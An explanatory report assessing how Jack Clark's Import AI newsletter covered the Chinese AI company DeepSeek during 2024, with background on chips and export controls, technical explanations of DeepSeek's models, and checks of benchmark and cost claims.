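# Import AI's coverage of DeepSeek in 2024, before the shock over DeepSeek-R1

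## What were Import AI and DeepSeek at the start of 2024?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. In 2024 he wrote several times about DeepSeek, a young Chinese company that makes language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek then. In January 2025 the company released a model called DeepSeek-R1. A week later technology shares fell, and politicians in Washington wanted to know how a firm they had barely heard of had come so close to the best American laboratories. Import AI had by then been covering DeepSeek for a year. How much warning that gave its readers depends partly on the newsletter's purpose and partly on what anyone could have known about DeepSeek at the start of 2024.

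### Jack Clark and his newsletter

Clark started as a reporter, and on the newsletter's own page he describes himself as formerly the world's only distributed systems reporter, at the technology site The Register, and then the world's only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. He later became policy director at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then helped found Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. He says he wants Import AI to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, because he thinks closing gaps in who knows what will help keep society stable. The alarm over R1 is a fair test of that aim, since it was largely about a company that specialists already knew.

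The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a biography from about 2022, gives Import AI's readership as more than 25,000. An undated biography on Clark's website gives 70,000 a week, and the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, a more recent event page from Oxford, gives more than 100,000. At the start of 2024 the number was probably between 25,000 and 70,000, which is large for a digest of research papers but very small compared with a financial newspaper's audience.

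The newsletter's format hardly varies. The first issue of the year, Clark's *Import 355* (2024), had seven items and a short science fiction story, and the next week's had five items and a story. An item opens with a headline and a one-line gloss, then summarises a paper or a product under short subheads. Clark gives his own view near the end, in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". One item in that first issue covered PowerInfer, software from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for running language models on home computers. Clark reports the researchers' measurement that a graphics card costing about $2,000 ran only 18% slower than one costing around $20,000. In his comment, he generalises that people do more of something as it gets cheaper, and predicts that the technology will spread.

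Readers have to check the summary and the comment differently. The numbers in a summary are usually the developers' own, and Clark does not rerun their tests, so a faithful summary is only as accurate as the paper. In the comment, he can make errors of his own. He meant to take that risk more often in 2024, and in the same issue he promised more analysis of the "call it like I feel and see it" kind.

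Clark also had a stake in the subject. Anthropic sells models in the same market as DeepSeek, and it favours the American export controls that limit which chips DeepSeek can buy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said the company had "consistently supported" such controls, and accused DeepSeek of copying Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts and more than 150,000 exchanges with the model. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department, cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason for strong chip rules. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to a House committee, Clark urged Congress to strengthen the controls. He was already visiting Congress regularly in January 2024, when he told Axios (2024) between meetings with lawmakers that Anthropic wanted to be "quite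 honest brokers" of information.

These interests could push him in either direction. A strong DeepSeek supports the argument that the United States must guard its lead. But a DeepSeek that did well with few or inferior chips is the best evidence for people who think the export controls have failed, a view Anthropic has argued against. The policy papers also date from after R1, so they are weak evidence about Clark's motives a year earlier, though they are a reason to read his comments on China with some care. His summaries of DeepSeek's papers are less of a concern, because anyone can compare them with the originals.

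### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. By 2021 the fund had grown to 100 billion yuan. It had also been buying graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and on which most AI systems run. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023), the first public interview with Liang, reports that the fund had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019, and then about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in a supercomputer that cost a billion yuan. At most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, and all but High-Flyer were large technology firms.

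Liang told Yu that curiosity was the main motive, and compared the purchase to buying a piano for a household that is eager to play. A business partner later described him to the *Financial Times* as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about a 10,000-chip cluster and whom nobody took seriously (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Yu's interview appeared in Chinese in May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. Its readers knew that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, that it was aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), and that Liang planned to make most of its results public.

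He kept to that plan. DeepSeek publishes papers on how it builds its models and releases the models for anyone to download. In a second interview, from July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that the company lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, and that its real protection against rivals was the experience of its staff. High-Flyer paid for everything, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to object. This openness mattered a good deal to a newsletter writer who works mainly from papers, because he could study DeepSeek's methods soon after each release, which he could not do with OpenAI's.

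American rules on these chips changed twice in the years before 2024. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reconstructs what happened. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. (Link speed matters because a large model is trained on many chips that must keep exchanging results.) Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017. Instead Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 by blowing fuses already on the chip, left the processing power unchanged and sold the result as the A800. The H800 applied the same idea to the newer H100, with some minor re-engineering. Both chips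 were legal to sell to China until the government banned them in October 2023, although former officials told CSIS that it had understood the problem by December 2022.

The delay helped Chinese buyers a lot. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, rates the H800's performance as equal to the H100's, and the computing performance of the H20, another Nvidia chip available to Chinese buyers, as 6.7 times worse. At the start of 2024, DeepSeek could lawfully own A100s imported before the controls and H800s imported during the year-long gap, but it could not lawfully import more of either. It is uncertain how many chips it had. ChinaTalk cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, far more than the 10,000 A100s the company acknowledged.

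Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories might need four times the computing power of the world's leaders to get the same result: twice as much because of how their models were designed and trained, and double that again because they used data less efficiently. Anthropic and Clark later quoted that estimate in Washington as evidence that the export controls were having an effect.

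### What the technical terms mean

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it estimates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, and repeats. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. As a rough guide, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 356*, equates 641 tokens with 400 to 500 words. The model's parameters are numbers that store what it has learned, and training adjusts them step by step to improve its predictions. The larger version of DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general model, has 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on two trillion tokens, or well over a trillion words at Clark's rate.

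Developers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The same issue of Import AI describes REBUS, a benchmark of 333 puzzles in which pictures and letters spell out a word or phrase. OpenAI's GPT-4V solved 24% of them, Google's Gemini Pro 13.2% and the best freely available model 1.8%. Such scores make models easy to rank, but they can mislead when a model's training data included similar questions. In October 2024, Clark reported in *Import AI 387* that Apple had slightly varied the questions in a popular mathematics benchmark and found signs of this problem in most of the models it tested.

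An open-weight model is one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek-V3's licence lets users copy, change and redistribute the model for free, even commercially, but forbids military use. People, including Clark and DeepSeek, often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because the training data usually stays private.

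A mixture of experts is a way to make a model large while limiting the calculation needed for each token. Part of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called "experts", and only a few of them are used for each token. V3 uses eight out of 256, plus one that processes every token, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek's announcement of V3 (2024) lists 671 billion parameters in all, of which 37 billion, or about one in eighteen, are active for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory.

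A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it to produce long chains of intermediate steps, and its answers tend to improve when it writes more of them. OpenAI previewed the best-known early example, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek later previewed its own reasoning model. The Decoder noted that users could watch DeepSeek's model work through a problem, while OpenAI showed only a summary.

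### From DeepSeek LLM to R1

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM paper | Open-weight models with 7 and 67 billion parameters |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | A mixture of experts, so cheap to use that Chinese rivals cut their prices |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Preview of a reasoning model, on DeepSeek's website only |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | A much larger mixture of experts with open weights |
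| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | An open-weight reasoning model with V3 as its base |
| 27 January 2025 | Share fall | Nvidia and other technology stocks drop |

DeepSeek's two releases at the end of 2024 are the most relevant to how surprising R1 should have been. In its announcement of R1-Lite-Preview (2024), two months before R1, DeepSeek claimed to match OpenAI's o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems and promised open models soon. V3 came out over Christmas. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), linking to *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, noted that the weights had appeared without documentation a day before the paper. R1 followed 25 days later.

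### Five tests of a warning

A newsletter can describe a model correctly without warning readers about its consequences. Readers can check a report that DeepSeek's model outscores an American one against the published results the same day. Forecasting that investors will therefore doubt the demand for Nvidia's chips also requires beliefs about markets, which benchmarks don't measure. Clark's comments include both reports and forecasts. In the first issue of 2024, after an item on a cheap household robot, he forecast that this might "perhaps" be the year in which robots started to become robust. Many of his other comments only say what a result reveals about the present.

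Five questions keep the different kinds of credit apart:

1. Was the coverage early? It had to come before 27 January 2025, and an item from the previous May deserves more credit than one from the previous week.
2. Was it specific? An item that names a model and gives its size, its scores or its method tells a reader more than a remark that China is catching up.
3. Was it correct? This covers the figures that Clark passed on from DeepSeek's papers as well as the judgements he added.
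4. Did it single DeepSeek out? Import AI covers several groups a week, many of them Chinese and many of them favourably, and praise in the usual tone gives a reader little reason to watch one company above the rest.
5. Did it name the consequences, meaning a fall in technology shares and a political reaction in Washington? A careful reporter could pass the other four tests without ever making a forecast. This one requires it.

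## What did Import AI say about DeepSeek, and when?

Clark wrote about DeepSeek in at least four issues of Import AI in 2024, and his opinion of the company rose over the year. In January he presented it as one of many teams that could build a decent language model. By December he thought it was probably China's best research team for its size, and that Chinese laboratories lacked only computing power. He then skipped DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, and didn't write about the company again until 27 January 2025, the day technology shares fell.

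### January 2024: one capable team among many

Issue 356, dated 15 January 2024, has an item on DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general model. In the headline, Clark calls it "a really good LLaMa-style language model". LLaMA is Facebook's family of open-weight models, and DeepSeek had kept most of LLaMA's design. After the main training, DeepSeek used about 1.5 million example conversations to teach the model to answer requests. Mathematics problems made up 46.6% of the examples meant to make it helpful. Clark also jokes that nobody should ask it about Tiananmen, since a Chinese company has to fit its models to the government's preferences.

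His evidence is DeepSeek's own test results. The 67-billion-parameter model beat Facebook's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on most tests in English and all the tests in Chinese. On programming problems, a Hungarian school exam and a test of following instructions, it came "a distant second" to OpenAI's GPT-4 but did better than several other Chinese models.

Clark concludes with a broader point, that papers like this show how well people now understand language models, since many teams around the world can build one from start to finish. A reader of the item would have learned that DeepSeek was competent and that many other teams were too.

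### May 2024: DeepSeek-V2

Four months later, Clark led *Import AI 372* (13 May 2024) with DeepSeek-V2, which he called "a surprisingly powerful language model". The item was his fullest technical account of the company's work that year. V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips to train it on 8.1 trillion tokens, about four times as many as its first model.

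Clark picks out multi-head latent attention as the notable invention. When a language model continues a text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. With long texts, this store fills much of the chip's memory and limits how fast the model can run. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values together into one smaller set, which makes the model "way cheaper" to run, in Clark's words, though he gives no price.

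Clark describes two other pieces of engineering. DeepSeek divided its mixture of experts into smaller experts than usual, so that each could specialise more, and kept some active for every token to hold knowledge that the others would otherwise duplicate. It also wrote its own low-level code for Nvidia's chips. Clark thinks this is telling, because few programmers can write such code well, and he calls those who can "inscrutable wizards".

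He concludes from all this that DeepSeek has a team that "deeply understands the infrastructure" needed to train ambitious models, and that China has many talented teams despite the export controls. He writes that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones. He gives no date for this forecast and does not hedge it.

The evidence for the headline, "DeepSeek makes the best coding model in its class", is weaker, because Clark quotes no coding score. The scores he quotes are for mathematics, where V2 narrowly beat the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, by 43.6% to 42.2%. He adds that V2 also won on a Chinese test of general knowledge. He names only open-weight models as rivals and doesn't compare V2 with GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Subscribers could tell that V2 was unusually efficient and among the best models anyone could download, but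 not how far it was behind the best closed models.

### September 2024: the chips and a dated prediction

Clark then didn't mention DeepSeek for eleven issues, although the company kept publishing. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a way to train a model to write mathematical proofs. The method translates competition problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It then discards the poor translations and generates proofs for a model to learn from. Clark covered neither this paper nor DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model from the same year.

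Clark was interested in the subject. In issue 378 he wrote a long item about Tencent's method for generating mathematics problems by machine, and in issue 380 he covered a Google DeepMind system that also wrote proofs in Lean. But the omission may not mean much, because Clark was the newsletter's only author. For example, he explained that issue 376 was very short because he had spent the weekend looking after his child alone.

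Clark (2024) returned to DeepSeek on 2 September 2024 in *Import AI 384*, calling it a "Chinese wunderkind" and one of the country's most sophisticated AI start-ups. The item is about Fire-Flyer 2, a system of 10,000 A100 chips that the company used to train models. DeepSeek had connected the chips through PCIe, a standard computer connection, and written its own software to move data between them. According to DeepSeek's engineers, the system reached about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system on a basic calculation, at 60% of the cost and energy use. If those figures are right, it provided almost 40% more computing per dollar than Nvidia's system.

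Clark reads the cluster as a response to export controls, although Nvidia could sell A100s freely in China until October 2022. He also does not mention that DeepSeek had trained V2 on H800s, which he had reported in May. Together, the two items showed that the company had at least two large groups of Nvidia chips, and that the newer ones were close to the best available in the United States.

Clark ends the item by predicting that "in a couple of years" Chinese companies will regularly get better use out of their chips than Western laboratories do. That would be about September 2026. His standard is demanding because it includes "informally known numbers" from Western laboratories as well as published ones. Outsiders will find it hard to apply because only people inside the industry hear the informal numbers.

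Two issues earlier, in issue 382, Clark had argued that export controls had made it far harder for China to train models approaching GPT-4, so the country would need to build on models that others released openly. He was writing about ChipExpert, a teaching assistant for students of chip design that Chinese researchers had made by adapting LLaMA 3. His argument fits awkwardly with his praise of V2, which DeepSeek had designed and trained itself. Both views could be true, but of different companies, and Clark drew that distinction himself in December.

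### December 2024: "the only challenge remaining is compute"

In issue 393 of Import AI, dated 3 December 2024, Clark ranks DeepSeek as "likely the best AI research team in China on a per-capita basis". The headline uses the phrase "China's best AI team", without either qualifier. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that he has previously described DeepSeek's talent and output as being in the same range as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The items from January, May and September contain no such comparison.

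Clark relies on two pieces of evidence. One is DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had put on its website thirteen days earlier. He writes that DeepSeek was the first company to match OpenAI's o1 publicly, and calls this a further sign of its sophistication. He quotes no scores, but he told his readers almost eight weeks before the R1 shock that a Chinese company had caught up with OpenAI's newest kind of model.

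His other source is the July interview with Liang Wenfeng, which a researcher named Zihan Wang had recently translated. Clark cites Liang's remark that chips, rather than money, were the problem. He also calls it an open secret that many Chinese companies were just "re-skinning" LLaMA. DeepSeek had refused because it thought copying would not teach it the skills it needed for more advanced systems. So by December Clark was distinguishing DeepSeek from most of the Chinese industry.

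He ends with a broader comment, which is his strongest statement about Chinese AI in these items. He writes that Chinese companies already have the data, talent, money and intuitions about scale, and that only compute still separates them from the leading Western laboratories. He also cites recent models from Alibaba and Tencent as support.

In an estimate Clark quotes a few paragraphs earlier, Liang attributed the need for four times the computing power to weaker model design and training and to less efficient use of data. A laboratory can make up for these gaps in technique with more chips, but it can also close them with better research, which Liang said DeepSeek was trying to do. Clark's conclusion therefore goes further than the interview does. It also rests partly on the word of a founder who had good reason to blame the chip ban.

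Clark mentions DeepSeek once more in the same issue, in an item about training models across computers in different countries. DeepSeek is his example of a company that has trouble getting advanced chips and might pool its resources with others.

### The missing model

DeepSeek's next big release, V3, did not get the same attention. Issue 395 of Import AI came out on 23 December 2024, three days before DeepSeek announced the model. The issue's main news on reasoning models was OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1. Clark forecast faster progress in 2025 than in 2024 and wrote that "basically no one is pricing in" how drastic it would be. He did not mention DeepSeek, although less than three weeks earlier he had credited it with matching o1.

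The next issue, *Import AI 396*, came out four weeks later, on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. It does not mention V3, which had been out for 25 days. Clark leads with Microsoft's plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025, which he takes as a sign that the company is "very, very confident" of large revenues. Other items cover Intel's struggles against Nvidia, a hobbyist who built a nuclear fusor in a kitchen with Claude's help, and a programmer's experiment in repeatedly asking a language model to "write better code".

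The holidays probably explain part of the gap. Also, according to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, observers widely thought V3 impressive, especially for its low training budget, but the excitement was muted because attention had moved to reasoning models. Even so, Clark had reason to cover V3 sooner, because he had praised DeepSeek's efficiency in May and September and V3 was the best evidence yet for that view. He also had room for it on 20 January. Clark posts about AI on Twitter too, so the gap applies only to the newsletter. Subscribers who relied on Import AI alone first heard of V3 on the 32nd day after its release.

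### January 2025: R1 and "guaranteed" proliferation

V3 appears in a parenthesis in *Import AI 397* (27 January 2025). Clark calls it a "very powerful exciting model" with about 700 billion parameters and explains how DeepSeek turned it into R1. He does not give the cost of training either model. He writes that R1 broadly matches o1 on a range of reasoning tasks and challenges the idea that Western companies have a significant lead. He then discusses what he thinks other people have missed.

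DeepSeek made R1 in several steps, as he describes them:

1. It trained V3 on a small number of long worked solutions.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic that have clear answers.
3. It used the resulting model to produce a large set of worked solutions, and added examples of other tasks, such as writing.
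4. It trained V3 again on this collection.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 of these samples to train smaller models from Alibaba and Facebook, without repeating the reinforcement learning. Several of them approached OpenAI's o1-mini on competitive programming problems and beat it on a mathematics test. (Clark's headline has 800,000 "tokens", which is a slip. Each sample contains a question, the reasoning and an answer, so it runs to many tokens.)

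This second result interested Clark because of its consequences for policy. Governments that want to control powerful AI usually think first of the resources that go into it, such as chips and electricity. If a strong model's written reasoning can turn another model into a reasoner, they also have to stop that reasoning from leaking. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning from users, which made copying harder. DeepSeek had now released the weights of a comparable model, so anyone could generate as many samples as they liked. Clark thought this made such controls "moot" and that AI capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward". He congratulated DeepSeek on its boldness.

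Clark calls proliferation "guaranteed" in the issue's title, but his argument is more limited, as he acknowledges that the method needs a good model to start with. Two weeks later, in *Import AI 399*, Clark (2025) wrote that the start-up Prime Intellect had "proved this out" by using R1 to produce 1.4 million samples for training reasoning models. That dataset shows that people could quickly use R1 as he had described, which is a narrower claim than the one in his title.

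The R1 item came out on the day of the share fall. In it, Clark wrote about who would be able to build reasoning models, and he was more alarmed about this than in any of the 2024 items. He did not mention Nvidia, investors or a reaction in Washington.

### How far did DeepSeek stand out?

Many subscribers probably read a newsletter's title and first item more carefully than the rest, and DeepSeek was featured there only once in 2024.

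| Issue | Place of the DeepSeek item | Related words in the issue's title |
|---|---|---|
| 356, January 2024 | Second of five | "China's good LLM" |
| 372, May 2024 | First of six | "DeepSeek's great new model" |
| 384, September 2024 | Fifth of six | None |
| 393, December 2024 | Last | "China VS the chip embargo" |
| 397, January 2025 | Fifth of six | "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed" |

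Clark covered other Chinese developers similarly. In *Import AI 363*, he put ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in the title for a training run on 10,000 GPUs. DeepSeek's cluster was about as large, but he did not put it in the title in September. In issue 370, he reported that a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had beaten GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro on a new visual reasoning test that the laboratory's own researchers had helped write.

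Clark used some of his most excited language about a Tencent method in issue 378. He had written nothing so dramatic about V2. Tencent's researchers had a language model invent a billion fictional people and used about a million of them to generate mathematics problems. A small model trained on those problems scored 64.9% on a standard test, against 73.4% for a version of GPT-4. Clark asked whether this was what the beginning of a "slow takeoff" felt like, meaning a gradual process in which AI systems help to build better ones.

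The December comment on compute also cites two items from the preceding weeks. Issue 391 covered Tencent's Hunyuan, a very large mixture of experts that broadly outperformed Facebook's LLaMA 3.1, and issue 392 covered Alibaba's Qwen, which Import AI ranked as the world's best open-weight model for code. Clark had said much the same of DeepSeek in May.

DeepSeek stands out because Clark repeatedly praised its team as well as its product. In May he admired the team's grasp of infrastructure. In September he saw signs of a start-up with years of experience, and in December he put it ahead of every other Chinese team for its size. A subscriber who read all of these items to the end would have had good reason to watch DeepSeek in particular. But Clark's larger conclusions were about China: its models would compete abroad, its companies would use their chips better, and its laboratories needed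 only more compute. A less attentive reader could easily have remembered those conclusions and forgotten DeepSeek's name.

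## Were its claims about DeepSeek right?

Clark was mostly right about DeepSeek's engineering. The design he praised in May made models cheap to run, and DeepSeek used it again in V3 and R1. He was less reliable on broader matters. His headline about coding went beyond his evidence, and his prediction that Chinese companies would make better use of their chips remains unproven. His claim that Chinese labs lacked only compute was too strong.

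### How V2 saved memory

Clark attributed V2's low running cost to multi-head latent attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method again and gives the sizes DeepSeek chose for V3, so anyone can work out the saving.

Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, which each pick out different information from the earlier text. In the standard design, every head stores a key and a value for each earlier token, both lists of 128 numbers. The key determines how relevant the token is to what comes next, and the value holds the information it contributes. That makes 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in every layer.

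DeepSeek's method works differently:

1. The model starts with its internal description of a token, a list of 7,168 numbers, and multiplies it by a learned matrix that shrinks it to 512.
2. It stores those 512 numbers, plus a single key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position and serves all the heads.
3. When a later token needs the earlier one, other learned matrices expand the 512 numbers into keys and values for all 128 heads.

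The software can avoid the expansion by merging the expansion matrices into neighbouring calculations and using the 512 numbers directly, as *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) explains. The model encodes position by rotating the key by an amount that differs from token to token. This rotation would make the merging impossible, so position needs its own key.

The total is 576 numbers for each token in each layer, less than 2% of the standard amount. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes across V3's 61 layers, instead of about 512.

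Few developers would have used the standard design for such a large model, though. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes two older ways to save memory. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one key and value, and multi-query attention makes all of them share. With V3's head sizes, and assuming eight groups for the grouped version, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Change with latent attention |
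|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32,768 | 98% less |
| Grouped-query, eight groups | 2,048 | 72% less |
| Multi-query | 256 | 125% more |
| Latent attention | 576 | |

A percentage saving in memory means little without its baseline. When DeepSeek compares V2 with its own older 67-billion-parameter model, the saving also depends on how many layers each model has and how many bits it uses to store each number. Multi-query attention needs the least memory, but it makes models worse. DeepSeek saved most of the memory without making the model worse.

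It is less clear how much better the method is than standard attention. In May, Clark quoted DeepSeek's claim of "superior performance", but in December DeepSeek described the quality only as comparable. The method also needs more calculation for each byte it stores than the grouped version does, so it suits chips with spare computing power but limited memory.

### Smaller experts

V2's other saving came from its mixture of experts. For each token, the model scores every expert by comparing its current description of the text with a learned vector for that expert. It uses only the highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs together, weighted by score. DeepSeek had tested the two changes Clark described, smaller experts and always-active ones, in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), four months before V2.

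Smaller experts allow many more combinations. A model that has 16 experts and uses two at a time has 120 possible pairs. If its developers cut each expert into four and use eight of the resulting 64, the amount of calculation stays the same, but the number of combinations rises to more than four billion. DeepSeek split experts into two and then into four, and overall performance improved each time. Keeping one expert active for every token also improved results on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek tried.

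Clark's description of V2 as significantly more efficient than its rivals was fair. V2 used 21 billion parameters for each token, while the LLaMA 3 model he compared it with used 70 billion, so V2 needed roughly 30% as much computation per token. But all 236 billion of V2's parameters still had to fit in memory, so the saving mattered most to a company serving many users at once. DeepSeek's smallest setup for generating text with V3 used 320 GPUs.

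### "The best coding model in its class"

DeepSeek later retested V2 for the V3 report. The base model scored 43.4% on mathematics, almost exactly the 43.6% Clark had reported. The chat version did much worse on code than his headline suggests. It solved 69.3% of a set of programming problems in eight languages, while GPT-4o, released the same day as Clark's issue, solved 80.5%. On LiveCodeBench problems published between August and November 2024, V2 solved 20.3% and GPT-4o solved 34.2%. Those problems could not have been in V2's training data, so this is the fairer test.

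Clark wrote "in its class", which presumably meant among open-weight models. The open-weight rivals in DeepSeek's retest all came out after May, so their scores can't disprove the headline, which may have been true for a few months. But they show that any lead was brief. The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September, solved 77.3% of the eight-language problems.

### What V3 cost

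V3 had the same basic design as V2, and DeepSeek's account of its cost became famous. DeepSeek multiplied the hours that its H800 chips had worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
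| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this kind. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, also found the total plausible, based on the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only the official training, not earlier research or trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. Some later accounts get the details wrong. In *Written Testimony* for the House science committee, Allen correctly wrote that the figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments, but he also wrote that it excluded post-training, which is the last stage in DeepSeek's own table and accounts for $10,000. More importantly, the table has no entry for training the early, internal version of R1 that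 DeepSeek used to produce V3's examples of reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a further 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, for R1. That brings the total for the two models to about $5.9 million. This figure also leaves out preparatory work, which DeepSeek did with a smaller model on its older A100 chips.

V3 was cheap to train, but DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had already spent far more on hardware. According to CSIS, High-Flyer had put about $180 million into two data centres, more than 30 times the quoted cost of V3.

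Even so, Facebook's largest LLaMA 3 model took 11 times as many GPU hours to train as V3. Clark had given the Facebook figure, 30.84 million, in his September issue. In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model beat the 3.1 version of the Facebook model on most benchmarks. Clark never compared the two models' GPU hours, although the comparison would have supported what he had written about V2.

### How close to the frontier?

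Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in January 2025 that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek's own tests suggest a slightly smaller gap. V3 beat GPT-4o, which was seven months older, by 59.1% to 49.9% on graduate-level science questions and by 42.0% to 38.8% on real software problems. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from October 2024, beat V3 on both tests, with 65.0% and 50.8%. On these scores, V3 was between two and seven months behind in science and software. In mathematics it was well ahead of both American models, and so not behind among models that answer without long reasoning. Neither source is neutral, since Amodei was judging a competitor and DeepSeek was testing its own model.

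Other observers were more impressed by the price. Second Thoughts called it "jaw-droppingly low", but said DeepSeek had an easier job than OpenAI had with GPT-4, because the field had advanced and imitation is easier than going first. The scaling formulas support a similar view, that DeepSeek combined known ideas unusually well, since they predicted V3's training time without assuming any secret technique.

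R1 was closer to the frontier than V3. DeepSeek compared it with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December, a month earlier:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 49.2% | 48.9% |
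| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Clark was right that R1 broadly matched o1 on reasoning. R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but was a little worse in science and much worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its filters could have missed reworded test questions in the training data.

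Better evidence comes from outside the company. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, three days before the share fall, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

DeepSeek also found that V3 could learn much of this ability without worked examples. It gave the base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a simple format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of training. The run took about eight days on 512 chips.

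### The prediction about chips

When Clark covered DeepSeek's paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), he predicted that Chinese companies would overtake Western ones in chip utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. The paper's headline figures show good value for money, but they don't measure utilization during training.

V3 is a better test. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. For V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Spread over the chip-hours of the main training run, that is about 343 trillion useful calculations per second per chip.

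The percentage depends on which peak speed one uses. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Stratechery's figure for the cluster implies a peak of about 1,940 trillion 8-bit calculations a second per chip, so V3's utilization was about 18%, or about 35% when measured against the 16-bit peak.

Facebook's largest LLaMA 3 model had 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and Facebook trained it on a similar amount of text, a little over 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 11 times as many chip-hours, so each chip did roughly the same amount of useful work per hour at both companies. V3 was cheaper to train because it used fewer parameters for each token.

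Equalling Facebook was an achievement all the same, because DeepSeek's task was harder. A mixture of experts has to send tokens back and forth between chips, and the H800's links are slow. At first, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

- It scheduled the work so that chips could communicate and calculate at the same time.
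- It limited each token to experts on at most four servers.
- It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and wrote some of the code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

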